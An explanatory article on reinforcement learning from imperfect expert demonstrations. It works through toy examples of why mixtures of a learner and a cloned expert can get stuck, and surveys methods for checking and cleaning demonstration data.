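# Learning from sub-optimal demonstrations in reinforcement learning, and why ensembles of learner and expert get stuck

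## What it means to learn from an imperfect expert

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a decision-making program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn more numerical reward. This can take millions of attempts, so engineers often give the agent demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the same job. Each demonstration is a sequence of states and the actions the expert took in them. The expert may be a person, an older controller or another trained program, and it is often sub-optimal, meaning that it earns less than the best achievable total reward. An agent that relies on a sub-optimal expert can learn slowly or settle on a poor solution.

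### A corridor with two exits

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, explains the basic quantities with a row of five cells. A slightly altered version shows how experts can mislead. Three inner cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, lie between two exits. The agent starts in cell 1 and steps left or right until it leaves. Its current cell is the state, and each step is an action. The left exit gives a reward of 0.5 and the right exit gives 1 (in Murphy's version, only one end gives a reward). The return is the total reward of an episode, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor, here 0.9, for every step of delay. Leaving immediately by the left exit returns 0.5. Walking right takes three steps and returns 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, the highest possible return.

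A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from there on. The advantage of an action is how much more return the agent can expect by taking that action once and then going back to its policy, compared with following the policy throughout. For an agent that always walks right, cell 1 has value 0.81, and stepping left there has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31. For an agent that always walks left, cell 1 has value 0.5 and cell 2 has value 0.45, because the agent needs one more step from there. If this agent steps right from cell 1, it will then turn round, for a return of 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. Stepping right therefore has an advantage of 0.405 − 0.5 = −0.095, even though it is the first step of the best route, because advantage depends on what the agent would do next.

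Policy gradient methods work by nudging probabilities. In the simplest form the agent stores one adjustable number θ(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and a softmax function (exponentiate, then divide by the sum) turns these numbers into probabilities π(a|s). Training moves every number in the direction that raises the expected return V. For this case *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the slope as

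∂V/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where d(s) measures how often the agent visits the state, A is the advantage and γ is the discount factor. Practical algorithms estimate this slope from experience. REINFORCE, the plainest of them, plays an episode and makes each action it took more likely in proportion to the return that followed. The product form matters a good deal for what goes wrong later: an excellent action contributes almost nothing if the agent hardly ever tries it, or hardly ever reaches the state where it is available.

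### Why use an expert at all

An agent that flips a coin at every step in the corridor finds the right exit one time in four, which is often enough to learn from. But many tasks have sparse rewards, where nearly every action earns zero and the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it succeeds. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* points out that a policy that never reaches a reward has a gradient of exactly zero, however bad the policy is. The gradient can also be tiny when the agent is able to reach the reward. The same paper analyses a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each, where the agent picks the useful action less than a quarter of the time. For long chains, the gradient is no larger than (1/3) to the power H/4. At H = 600 that is below 10⁻⁷¹, though the policy is still far from optimal.

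Demonstrations help by showing the agent where the reward is. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, used a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up a box in the next room. It receives a reward only at the end. An unaided agent earned almost no reward throughout training, while agents advised by a program that a language model had written learned the task, even after the experimenters had damaged the advice. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) proposes a method that needs only a few successful demonstrations, which need not be optimal.

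What an agent can learn from a flawed expert depends on whether it also sees the reward, which it does not in pure imitation. The standard method, behaviour cloning, treats the demonstrations as a labelled dataset and trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the state. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe a performance "ceiling" that arises because the policy copies the expert's mistakes along with its skill and, without a reward or some other correcting signal, cannot tell them apart.

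In reinforcement learning with demonstrations, the agent still learns from reward, so it can learn from experience to depart from the expert's advice. Kadkol and Wong replaced the box-finding part of their advice with random moves, and following that advice alone earned a return of about 0.2. The agent trained with it ended far above that, close to agents with much better advice, though it took most of the training run to get there. Bad advice therefore doesn't have to limit the agent's final performance, but it sometimes seems to, and the remaining problem is to explain why.

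### Three kinds of fault

*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (Jing, Ma and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes demonstrations of imperfect quality from demonstrations that are too few, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration Using Local Ensemble and Reparameterization* (Wang and Liu, 2022) makes a similar distinction. But "quality" is too coarse a category, because it includes both noise and systematic error, which call for different remedies.

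Suppose a corridor expert knows the way but steps left by mistake one time in five. Its expected return from cell 1 is about 0.68 instead of 0.81. A clone that matches the expert's action frequencies has the same return of 0.68, but a clone that always takes the expert's most common action in each cell walks straight to the right exit. More recordings make the most common action easier to identify. The effect of noise also depends on where it occurs. In Kadkol and Wong's grid world, replacing the door-opening skill with random actions left the advice with a return of about 0.88, since an agent pressing buttons at random beside a door soon opens it. The return dropped to 0.2 when the agent wandered randomly in search of the box.

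A different expert knows only the left exit and takes it every time. Each of its recordings contains a false action, which is a demonstrated action that is worse than another one available in the same state. The noisy expert's false actions are scattered, but this expert's are the same in every recording, so collecting more recordings only makes the clone more certain. Programs are prone to this kind of error because they repeat themselves. Kadkol and Wong saw advice that led in closed loops or alternated between the same few actions without making progress.

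Their controlled tests, however, replaced skills with random actions, so the encouraging results are mostly evidence about random error. A side experiment comes closer to testing systematic error. It used handwritten advice that was based only on the cell directly ahead and could not put the steps in order, so an agent might be advised to try the door before it had the key. Agents with this advice levelled off near 0.1 on the key-and-box task, while most agents trained by the same method with one randomised skill in their advice recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7. The two sets of advice also differed in other ways (the randomised kind had access to the full state of the grid), so the comparison is only suggestive.

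Even a perfect expert's demonstrations can be poor training data if they cover too few states. If every recording starts in cell 2 and heads right, the data contain nothing about cell 1. The cloned expert will still produce an action there, because a neural network gives an output for any input, but nobody demonstrated that action. As Murphy explains, behaviour cloning makes this worse because training keeps the error low in the states the expert visited, but the clone's small errors carry it into other states, where the error may be large. Wang and Liu count such limited data as sub-optimal even when the expert was optimal. *Fill in the Blanks* adds that few demonstrations and sparse reward can leave the agent with a weak initial policy.

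Real datasets can have all of these problems at once. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) lists limited skill, resource constraints and data corruption among the reasons demonstrators are sub-optimal, and notes that the data often come from several imperfect demonstrators.

### Ceiling, local optimum, plateau

People often say an agent is "stuck" when its learning curve flattens below the best achievable return, but the word can mean several things.

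A learner may stop improving at the expert's level. The clone of the slipping expert that settles at 0.68 has met its training objective, so further training on that objective will not improve it. An agent that sees the reward can also get stuck if it earns a permanent bonus for resembling the expert. Jing and colleagues prove that when the expert is imperfect, this combined objective can converge to a suboptimal policy.

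A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy is better. In the corridor, always walking left is a local optimum. The agent starts in cell 1 and leaves at once, so it never visits cells 2 and 3, and its behaviour there has no effect on its return. Occasionally stepping right from cell 1 lowers the return, as the advantage of −0.095 showed. That step raises the return only once the agent would walk right in cells 2 and 3 nearly half the time, and the agent has no experience in those cells to learn this from.

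On a plateau, by contrast, improvement is possible but very slow. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with a single state and three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The agent starts by choosing them with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, for an average reward of 0.149. Each action's parameter moves at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. For the best action that is 0.01 × 0.851, or about 0.009, and for the second-best it is 0.05 × 0.751, or about 0.038. The second-best action gains more than four times as fast because the agent already tries it more often, and the policy concentrates on it. From then on, the best action is only 0.1 better than what the agent usually does, and the agent almost never takes it. Even with exact gradients, ordinary policy gradient needed over 7000 iterations to escape the plateau, though theory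 guarantees that it eventually will in this setting.

The wait can be far longer. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs tasks with many states in which the best action's parameter falls during a long early phase of training.

Whether an agent faces a plateau or a true local maximum depends partly on how its policy is parameterized. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) shows that when every action has its own parameter, gradient ascent on some problems stays on a plateau at least 0.9 below the best value for a number of iterations proportional to the number of actions. It also shows that when actions share features, so that changing one changes others, the number of true local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

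One can test whether imitating the expert has capped an agent's performance by comparing the return at which the agent levels off with the expert's own return, then removing the imitation objective and training on reward alone. If the agent's return then rises, the imitation objective was limiting it. The size of the gradient is not enough to identify why the agent stopped improving. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* stresses that a gradient can be small because the policy is nearly optimal or because the agent seldom visits the states where it could do better.

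An agent that already trains on reward alone is on a plateau if some small change to its policy would raise the return, even slightly, and at a local optimum if no small change would. This is hard to measure when returns are noisy, so researchers usually keep training and wait. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) defines a plateau as a point where improvement has slowed to below some small rate and is about to speed up again, so nobody can be sure of a plateau until it is over. Kadkol and Wong write that their badly advised agents "plateau" near 0.1, but a flat curve with no later upturn fits a local optimum equally well.

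### Two meanings of "ensemble"

The word "ensemble" also causes confusion. A critic ensemble is a set of value estimators that the agent trains in parallel, and none of them acts. When they disagree, the agent has reason to distrust its estimates, and Murphy describes methods that subtract a penalty for disagreement before choosing an action.

A policy ensemble is a weighted mixture of a learner and cloned experts. The learner trains on reward and can depart from the expert. At each step the agent draws its action from the mixture, so a cloned expert with a weight of 0.3 chooses the action on about three steps in ten, even when its choice is wrong.

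Wang and Liu, who designed LEARN-SAM to repair such mixtures, claim that with sub-optimal or false demonstrations a policy ensemble "may get stuck in a local optimum" and have no chance of escaping "in a reasonable or realistic time frame". They neither prove this nor test it directly, so it is unclear whether the mixture traps the agent at all. If it does, the trap could be a local optimum, as they write, or a plateau, which would fit their second phrase just as well.

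## How a mixture of learner and expert gets trapped

Wang and Liu compare LEARN-SAM with five other methods on six simulated control tasks, but not with the plain mixture of learner and cloned experts that it modifies. They do give the exact formula for that mixture, which is enough to work out how training changes it. The toy tasks below and their numbers are illustrations based on that formula, not published results. They can show that a trap is possible, but not how often real agents get trapped.

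### The formula and its gradients

With one cloned expert, the policy ensemble is

π(a|s) = v · π_L(a|s) + w · π_E(a|s), with v = 1 − w

where π_L is the learner, π_E is the cloned expert, w is the expert weight and v is the learner's share of control. (Wang and Liu allow several experts, each with its own weight.) The cloned expert stays frozen. Training adjusts the learner's parameters and w together, in whatever direction raises the mixture's expected return J, so no engineer decides how far to trust the expert.

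Write Q(s, a) for the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the mixture from then on. For a softmax learner with one parameter θ(s, a) per action, the slope is

∂J/∂θ(s, a) = v · d(s) · π_L(a|s) · [Q(s, a) − Q_L(s)] / (1 − γ)

where Q_L(s) is the average of Q over the learner's own choices. Compared with the formula for an agent on its own, there is a new factor v in front, so a learner with a tenth of the control gets a tenth of the slope. There is also a change that is easier to miss, which is that d and Q now describe the mixture. An action looks good to the learner only if it pays off when the expert may take over at the next step. Many actions that would be excellent for a competent agent acting alone fail that test.

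The slope for the expert weight is

∂J/∂w = Σ d(s) · [Q_E(s) − Q_L(s)] / (1 − γ)

where the sum runs over states and Q_E(s) is the average of Q over the expert's choices. The weight rises whenever the expert's choices are better than the learner's on average, across all the states the mixture visits. An untrained learner chooses more or less at random, so even a mediocre expert usually wins this comparison, and early training pushes w up.

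*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves a simple version of this for one-step tasks. If all the policies in the mixture are fixed and gradient ascent trains only their softmax weights, the weight of every policy that earns less reward than the best one goes to zero. A learner isn't fixed, so it may overtake the expert. But it improves at a rate proportional to its weight v, which is shrinking in the meantime, so it may not do so in time.

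The problem gets worse when a better route needs several actions in a row that the expert never takes. If it needs k such actions, the learner must have control at all k steps, so the mixture completes the route v^k times as often as the learner would alone. For k = 5, that is 1/32 as often when w = 0.5 and 1/100,000 as often when w = 0.9.

In the corridor with two exits, suppose an expert that always steps left is mixed with a learner that has mastered the task and always steps right. The expected return is 0.5 for the expert alone and 0.81 for the learner alone. If they share control equally, the agent steps left or right with equal probability and its expected return is about 0.505. If the learner has only a quarter of the control, the return falls to about 0.475, so giving a perfect learner up to this much control makes the agent worse than the expert alone.

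### A two-step task with a trap

We can follow the training in full on a smaller task. In state 1, the agent can stop and receive a reward of 0.6, or go on to state 2. In state 2, the right action gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0. Rewards are not discounted. The expert always stops in state 1, so its demonstrations never include state 2, and the clone's behaviour there is arbitrary. We assume the clone picks the wrong action.

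Let p1 be the probability that the learner goes on when it has control in state 1, and p2 the probability that it picks the right action when it has control in state 2. The agent goes on with probability v·p1. It then earns 1 with probability v·p2, because the learner has to have control a second time. The expected return is

J = 0.6(1 − v·p1) + v²·p1·p2

and its three derivatives are

∂J/∂p1 = v(v·p2 − 0.6)

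∂J/∂p2 = v²·p1

∂J/∂v = p1(2v·p2 − 0.6)

The derivative for p1 is positive only if v·p2 exceeds 0.6, because going on gives up a certain 0.6 for a reward that the learner gets only if it keeps control and chooses the right action. If v is 0.5, going on is a mistake even for a learner that always chooses correctly in state 2, since its average reward would be 0.5. The derivative for p2 is never negative, so the learner always has some incentive to improve in state 2, but that incentive is scaled by v², so at v = 0.1 it is a hundredth of what it would be for a learner on its own.

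The derivative for v determines whether the learner ever gets more control. Since p2 cannot exceed 1, the term 2v·p2 stays below 0.6 whenever v is below 0.3. The gradient then keeps lowering v, however good the learner is in state 2, and p1 falls too. Eventually v or p1 reaches zero, and either way the agent always stops in state 1 and earns 0.6, although a return of 1 is available.

It is tempting to blame the learner's inexperience, but the trap is still there when the learner is perfect. With p1 = p2 = 1 the return depends only on v:

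| Learner's share v | Return with a perfect learner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

An agent that starts to the left of the dip and follows the slope goes to v = 0. This is a local optimum because nothing the learner does at v = 0 affects the return, and giving it a little control lowers the return, so more training of the same kind will not help.

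The same learner does not get trapped without an expert. With v = 1 and a starting point of p1 = p2 = 0.5, its return is initially 0.55. The slope for p1 is −0.1, so at first the agent learns to go on slightly less often. But the slope for p2 is 0.5, so p2 quickly rises above 0.6. The slope for p1 then turns positive, and the return climbs to 1. Adding an expert whose return is higher than this learner's initial return (0.6 against 0.55) can therefore lower the final return by 0.4.

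How the program represents its probabilities makes no difference below v = 0.3, but between 0.3 and 1 it can determine whether the agent recovers. Consider the same starting learner with an even split, v = 0.5. If training moves the three probabilities directly, at equal step sizes, p1 reaches zero while v is still about 0.46 and p2 has risen only to about 0.7. The agent is then stuck at 0.6 again, in a local optimum. If the probabilities come from softmax or sigmoid functions, p1 never quite reaches zero. With exact gradients, it falls to a few per cent and the agent reaches a plateau, where p2 and v keep rising slowly until it recovers.

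### Slow learning without a trap

Even without a local optimum, a mixture can learn very slowly. A task with one state is enough to show this.

Suppose there are two actions, worth 1 and 0. The expert picks the better action 94% of the time and earns 0.94 on average. The learner starts by picking it half the time and earns 0.5, so the expert's lead D is 0.44. The learner's slope is always positive, so there is no local optimum. A learner on its own needs a time T of about 20 to match the expert, where time is the number of updates multiplied by the step size.

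In the mixture, the learner improves at v times its normal speed, so the delay depends on how fast v falls. Let w be a sigmoid function of a trained parameter u, that is, w = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and let u have the same step size as the learner. The slope of the return in u is w·v·D, and a change in u changes w by a further factor of w·v. So v falls at a rate of v²·w²·D, which is at most v²·D. If the lead D stays fixed and the learner starts with a share v0, it follows that

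v(t) ≥ v0 / (1 + v0·D·t)

Adding up the learner's progress over a time t gives at least ln(1 + v0·D·t)/D units of ordinary learning. The learner needs T of them, and solving for t gives

t ≤ (e^(D·T) − 1) / (v0·D)

For D = 0.44, v0 = 0.1 and T = 20, the bound is about 150,000. Solving the same equations exactly gives about 120,000, so the bound is fairly close. The learner would need only 20 alone, or 200 if its share stayed at 0.1 throughout. Nearly all of the delay therefore comes from the rise in w, which is exponential in D·T.

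Assuming a fixed lead is pessimistic, because D shrinks as the learner improves, and the pressure on w shrinks with it. By the time the learner picks the better action 80% of the time, the expert's lead has fallen to 0.14. Accounting for the shrinking lead lowers the bound from 150,000 to about 1,600, which is still roughly 75 times as long as learning alone. When the learner draws level with the expert, v is only about 0.01, and the learner's advantage over the expert can never exceed 0.06, so w takes well over a thousand further units to come back down.

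How much D shrinks depends on the task. Here, every small improvement in the learner immediately raises its reward. In a sparse-reward task, the learner may earn nothing until it has mastered a sequence of actions, so the expert's lead could stay near its full size for most of training, and the figure for the fixed lead would then be the better guide.

The bound also depends on the step sizes. If u moves at a tenth of the learner's speed, the bound with a fixed lead drops from 150,000 to about 320. Adapting the weight slowly gives the learner time to catch up, and it is easy to try.

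### Restricted policy classes

Researchers have studied the same kind of trap without an expert, in policy gradient methods that search only a limited set of policies. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) explains that local search improves the policy until it reaches a stationary point, where following the slope brings no further improvement. That point may be a local maximum or a saddle point.

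*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example that is almost exactly a policy ensemble. There are two states, left and right. Staying in the left state costs 1 per step, staying in the right state costs nothing, and crossing in either direction costs 2. The agent must go right with the same probability θ in both states. Always going right (θ = 1) is optimal. But if θ starts small, raising it a little increases the cost, so gradient descent takes θ to zero.

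If θ is the learner's share of control, this example is a mixture of a perfect learner that always goes right and an expert that always goes left. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) uses the same example with a discount factor of 0.8 and a 60% chance of starting in the left state, which puts the turning point near θ = 0.32. From this set-up, one can calculate that the total discounted cost is 5.4 for always going left, about 6.7 at the turning point, and 1.2 for always going right. If the learner started with less than about a third of the control, following the gradient would reduce its share to zero, even though it is perfect.

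DeWeese and Qu also explain why following the gradient misses the better policy. When θ increases from 0 by a tiny amount dθ, any trajectory in which the agent goes right m times has a probability of at most (dθ)^m, because the agent draws each action independently. For m = 2 or more, this is negligible next to dθ, so those trajectories don't affect the gradient. The gradient reflects only the effect of going right once and then left again, for which the agent is penalized for two crossings and receives no reward. They call the gradient "myopic" for this reason. The v² term in the two-step task becomes negligible near v = 0 in the same way, because one departure from the expert lowers the return by 0.6 and the agent gains reward only by departing twice in a row.

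Bhandari and Russo prove that, under certain conditions, every stationary point in a restricted set of policies is optimal. The main condition is that the set is closed under policy improvement. This means that for any policy in the set, the set also contains the policy that takes the best action in each state, assuming that the agent goes back to the old policy afterwards. The proof also requires that the one-step improvement problem has no bad stationary points of its own, that the return is suitably smooth, and that episodes start in a wide enough range of states. The policy set in their left-right example isn't closed. If the agent nearly always goes left, the best single step is to stay in its current state, which requires going left in one state and right in the other, and a policy with one shared θ can't do that.

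How this applies to a learner and an expert depends on what the program trains. If the learner is frozen and only w changes, the available policies lie on a line between two fixed policies, and the left-right example applies directly.

If w is fixed and only the learner changes, the agent can never stop taking the expert's bad actions, so the set isn't closed either. But Bhandari and Russo's second result, for nearly closed sets, limits the shortfall at any stationary point to a constant times the one-step error. For a fully flexible learner, that error is w times the average loss from taking the expert's actions instead of the best single action. A small fixed w can therefore do only limited harm, as long as the starting states are varied enough to keep the constant small.

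If both v and the learner can change, as in Wang and Liu's formula, the set contains every policy the learner can represent, since v can go to 1. The trap remains even when a fully flexible learner makes the set closed, because the one-step problem now has bad stationary points. The return depends on the product of v and the learner's probabilities. At v = 0, improving the learner doesn't change the return, and raising v gives more weight to a learner that is still poor, so each change would help only if the other came first.

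More varied starting states do not necessarily fix this. If one episode in ten of the two-step task begins in state 2, then at v = 0 and p1 = p2 = 0.5, episodes that begin in state 1 contribute −0.27 to the slope for v and those that begin in state 2 contribute +0.05. The total is still negative, so the agent stays at that point.

Poor starting states can also trap an agent that has no expert, as in the corridor. Bhandari and Russo show the same for a similar chain of states. So when a mixture gets stuck on a hard exploration problem, the expert may not be the cause. Training the learner without the expert is a way to check whether it still gets stuck.

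### What the trap depends on

The strict trap in the two-step task depends on the expert having a single weight for all states. If the learner had separate shares v1 and v2 in the two states, the slope for v2 would be v1·p1·p2, which is never negative. The expert would therefore lose control in state 2, where its advice is bad, but could keep it in state 1 for the time being. Bhandari and Russo prove something similar for tasks of fixed length. If each stage has its own parameters and episodes can start at any stage, the set of policies only needs to contain an optimal policy to make every stationary point optimal, again provided that the one-step problem is well behaved. Wang and Liu's main fix also uses weights that vary by state.

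The trap also depends on the agent choosing between learner and expert again at every step. If it chose once per episode, a learner that reached state 2 would still be in control there. The slope for v would then be p1(p2 − 0.6), which is positive whenever p2 exceeds 0.6, however small v is. DeWeese and Qu propose a compromise in which the agent draws a policy and keeps it for k steps. Even with a draw at every step, the outlook is better if the useful policies never lose their weight. In *Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning*, Zaki, Mohan and colleagues (2022) prove that gradient ascent finds the best mixture of fixed controllers, at a rate that depends on the useful policies keeping their weight. They observe in experiments that the policies do so, but do not prove it.

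*Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (He, Neumann et al., 2026) studies mixtures in which every component is trainable and the weights depend on the state, with a bonus for random behaviour added to the reward. It shows that the best stationary point of such a mixture is at least as good as the best one for a single component, when both exist. Training may not find that point, but the result suggests that the trap comes from combining a frozen component with a weight shared across states, not from mixing itself.

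The last requirement is that training takes small steps along the ordinary gradient. The derivation fits Wang and Liu's own system imperfectly here, because they train with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which limits how much each update changes the action probabilities rather than how far it moves the parameters. The idealized form of this method, called the natural gradient, escapes the trap in the two-step task, even from v = 0.2 and p1 = p2 = 0.5. It rescales the small gradient in state 2, so the odds of the right action there grow at a constant rate, however rarely the agent reaches that state. Once that action is likely enough, going on to state 2 becomes worthwhile.

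But TRPO has to estimate all this from experience. At v = 0.2, the agent reaches state 2 in 10% of episodes and takes the right action there in 1% of all episodes, which is probably enough to learn from. At v = 0.02, the same learner succeeds once in 10,000 episodes, and most batches of data would contain no successes. If a TRPO-trained ensemble gets stuck, a shortage of successful episodes is a likelier explanation than the shape of the return. The agent would then be on a plateau, and more data per update should help.

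*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also provides direct evidence that the trap is not inevitable. In its method, learner and expert alternate control within each training episode, and the expert's share is a single parameter trained with the same objective as the policy. These conditions are close to those in which the mixture gets trapped in the two-step task. Yet the expert's share declines as the learner improves and eventually reaches zero, and the learner ends up better than the expert. The one-state task behaves the same way, since the learner can overtake the expert by gradual improvement and w eventually comes back down.

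Wang and Liu report something similar for LEARN-SAM itself. They tracked the learner's share on a simulated four-legged robot with demonstrations of different quality. The agent relied on its own policy when the demonstrations were poor and used the expert more when they were good. Those runs included both of their repairs, local weights and the removal of unhelpful advice, so they do not show whether the plain mixture would have adjusted as well.

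## Checking demonstrations for faults before training

The fault that traps the mixture in the two-step task is visible before training. Every recording ends in state 1, so listing the states in the data reveals that state 2 is missing. Checks like this take little effort compared with a failed training run. A sensible order is to check the reward each demonstration earned, then which states the data cover, then whether errors recur at the same decision, and finally whether the demonstrators differ in skill.

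### What each demonstration earned

A demonstration's return means little without two baselines, the return of a random agent and that of an agent trained on reward alone. A demonstration that earns no more than random play is probably not worth copying. If the reward-only agent beats the expert, imitating the expert may still save time early in training, but the learner shouldn't keep doing it. Li, Kash and Hofmann (2018), in *Learning good policies from suboptimal demonstrations*, found that a then-recent imitation-based method performed poorly on suboptimal data, and suggested comparing the learner's performance with the demonstrator's as a remedy.

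Comparing the expert with a reward-only agent is fair only if that agent has had a full training run. In the two-step task, the expert earns 0.6 and an agent that flips a coin in both states earns 0.55, so the expert looks competent. Only comparison with a trained agent, which earns 1, shows that the expert is sub-optimal. With sparse rewards, there may be no such agent. People often collect demonstrations because training on reward alone has failed.

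Even with good baselines, total return can fail to reveal a decisive wrong action, because it sums rewards over the whole episode and so measures how much the expert lost but not where. In the corridor with two exits, one expert steps from cell 1 to cell 2 and back twice before leaving by the right exit, which takes seven steps and returns 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Another leaves at once by the left exit and returns 0.5. The returns are nearly equal, but the first recording contains the whole route to the better exit plus four wasted steps, while the second consists of a single wrong action.

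*LOPAL* (Heidersberger, Jadav and Lee, 2026) similarly notes that when two robot recordings go wrong in different places, their overall scores do not show which is better at any given place. If every recording contains the same false action, as in the two-step task, all the returns are equal, so no recording stands out.

With a simulator, one can search for the decisive action by resetting to a demonstrated state, trying a different action and letting some policy finish the episode. In the two-step task, this reveals the false action only if that policy can handle state 2. If the cloned expert finishes the episode, going on to state 2 earns 0, so stopping looks correct.

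### Which states the data cover

A cloned policy chooses an action even in states the demonstrations don't cover, so gaps in the demonstrations are easy to miss. One can find them by running the clone and a partly trained learner for some episodes and measuring the distance from each state they visit to the nearest demonstrated state. Gaps matter most on possible routes to reward and early in an episode, because the rest of the episode depends on how it starts.

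In *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023), errors at the beginning of a recording did far more harm than errors at the end. A clone was trained to land a simulated spacecraft from 1,000 recordings, 60% of which had deliberate errors in 30% of their actions. The median reward was 144 when the errors came at the end and −228 when they came at the beginning, compared with roughly 270 for clean data. The experiment used wrong actions rather than missing ones, but a clone that has to guess in the opening states is in a similar position.

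### Whether errors are scattered or repeated

The next step is to group the data by state, or by cluster of similar states, and count the actions in each group. When errors are scattered, one action is clearly the most common and a few others appear occasionally. When nearly all the actions agree, the experts may be right or may all be making the same mistake, and the demonstrations alone aren't enough to tell which.

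Scattered errors are less harmful because a clone that takes the most common action doesn't copy them, as with the corridor expert who sometimes slips. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for an expert who picks uniformly at random some of the time and otherwise picks the best action. If there are four actions and the expert picks at random half the time, the best action still makes up 62.5% of the data and each of the others only 12.5%. With enough data, the best action is the most common one for any rate of random picks below 100%.

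The same authors trained a chess model on games by players rated up to 1000, and it played at about 1500 when it nearly always chose the move it gave the highest probability. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, and the authors link this to less diverse data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that this kind of improvement requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated.

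Consistent errors don't cancel out, and the damage they do depends on how the clone combines the data. A clone that picks the most common of several discrete actions is safe until the mistake becomes the majority. Dasgupta's results fit this. The reward stayed around 270 when 30% of the recordings contained errors, even when 90% of the actions in those recordings were wrong, but it fell to between −96 and −382 when 60% of the recordings contained errors.

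Many robots have continuous actions, such as a speed or a force. Engineers often train the clone to minimise squared error, which makes it output the average demonstrated action. Errors that are too high as often as too low average out. But if 40% of demonstrators make the same mistake, the average moves 40% of the way towards it, even though most demonstrators are right.

This is a likely reason for the drop in success that Bedi (2026) measured with a simulated robot arm in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*. In 40% of the demonstrations, the arm opened its gripper while carrying an object and dropped it. A clone trained on this mixture succeeded in 36.0% of trials, compared with 62.7% for a clone trained only on clean demonstrations. Noise also appeared to lower success. When 40% of the demonstrations had subtler faults, such as shaky movement or an early cut-off, success was 55.3%,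 compared with 72.0% for clean data. Bedi treats these results as suggestive because they varied so much between training runs.

Automatic quality scores mostly catch shaky movement. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, selected demonstrations for smoothness and got 16% higher success with a sixth of the data on RoboMimic, a robot manipulation benchmark. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks recordings by the frequencies in their motion, which picks out the inefficient control of non-expert users, but does not claim to capture every aspect of quality. Smoothness scores can miss a demonstration that moves steadily but releases the object at the wrong moment. On Bedi's dropped-object data, filtering by smoothness left success at 27.3%, below the result with no filter, though with three training runs the drop could be chance.

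The best of Bedi's seven filters compared each recording's path through the states with its nearest neighbours. It raised success to 48.0%, closing less than half the gap to the clean result. Another state-based filter identified the bad recordings nearly as well, but its clone reached only 37.3%, so Bedi recommends judging a filter by the policy it produces. The simulator was simple, and Bedi deliberately chose one fault that shows in the actions and one that shows only in the states, so the experiment's design partly explains why the action-based scores failed.

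### Whether demonstrators differ in skill

If several people recorded the data, it helps to note who made each recording and compare their returns and choices. Each person influences a clone trained on the pooled data in proportion to how much they recorded, so a beginner who recorded a lot can influence it more than an expert who recorded little.

Mixed skill can also be an advantage. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each expert is perfect in a different part of the task and acts at random elsewhere, taking the most common action outperforms every one of them, as long as the test covers more than one of those parts. But beginners who share a misconception make the same mistakes instead of acting at random, so the most common action may be wrong. Averaging continuous actions can also fail. In a driving task, Heidersberger and colleagues show that the average of several demonstrations can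 leave the track where one of the drivers had stayed on it.

*SynIL* (2026) describes several methods, including DemoDICE, that separate expert data from data of unknown quality and rely more on the expert data. These methods still require someone to decide which demonstrators to trust.

### Letting the majority decide

*Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021) turns the majority vote into a training method that needs no reward, labels or trusted set. The method splits the demonstrations into five groups, trains one clone on each and averages the clones' action probabilities. It then trains five new clones on the same data, weighting each demonstrated action by the probability that the previous average gave it. After five rounds, the average of the latest clones is the final policy. Because none of the clones learns from reward, the method can make the expert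 in a policy ensemble less noisy but can't replace the learner.

A state with two actions shows what the reweighting does. If a share q of the demonstrations take the good action and the clones fit the weighted data exactly, then each round multiplies the odds of that action by q/(1 − q). After M rounds its probability is

q^M / (q^M + (1 − q)^M)

For q = 0.6 and M = 5, the final policy chooses the right action 88% of the time, so it is much more reliable than the data. For q = 0.4 the figure is 12%, because the same procedure makes the clone choose the wrong action even more often than the data does.

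Sasaki and Yamashina tested the method on four simulated robots with experts that sometimes acted at random. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert without its random actions, the method scored 0.75 on average. An average of five ordinary clones scored 0.44, and a single clone scored 0.20. The method's scores ranged from 0.36 on Walker2d, a walking robot, to 1.06 on HalfCheetah, a running robot, where it did slightly better than the error-free expert. As Sasaki and Yamashina had predicted, the method did worse when the expert's errors were always the same action, because the most common action may then be the wrong one.

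They assume that errors are rare and equally likely in every state, and leave state-dependent errors to future work. This is a serious restriction for anyone worried about false actions. An expert who is right in 95% of states and always wrong in one has a good record overall, but none of the data from that one state is good, so no reweighting can help there.

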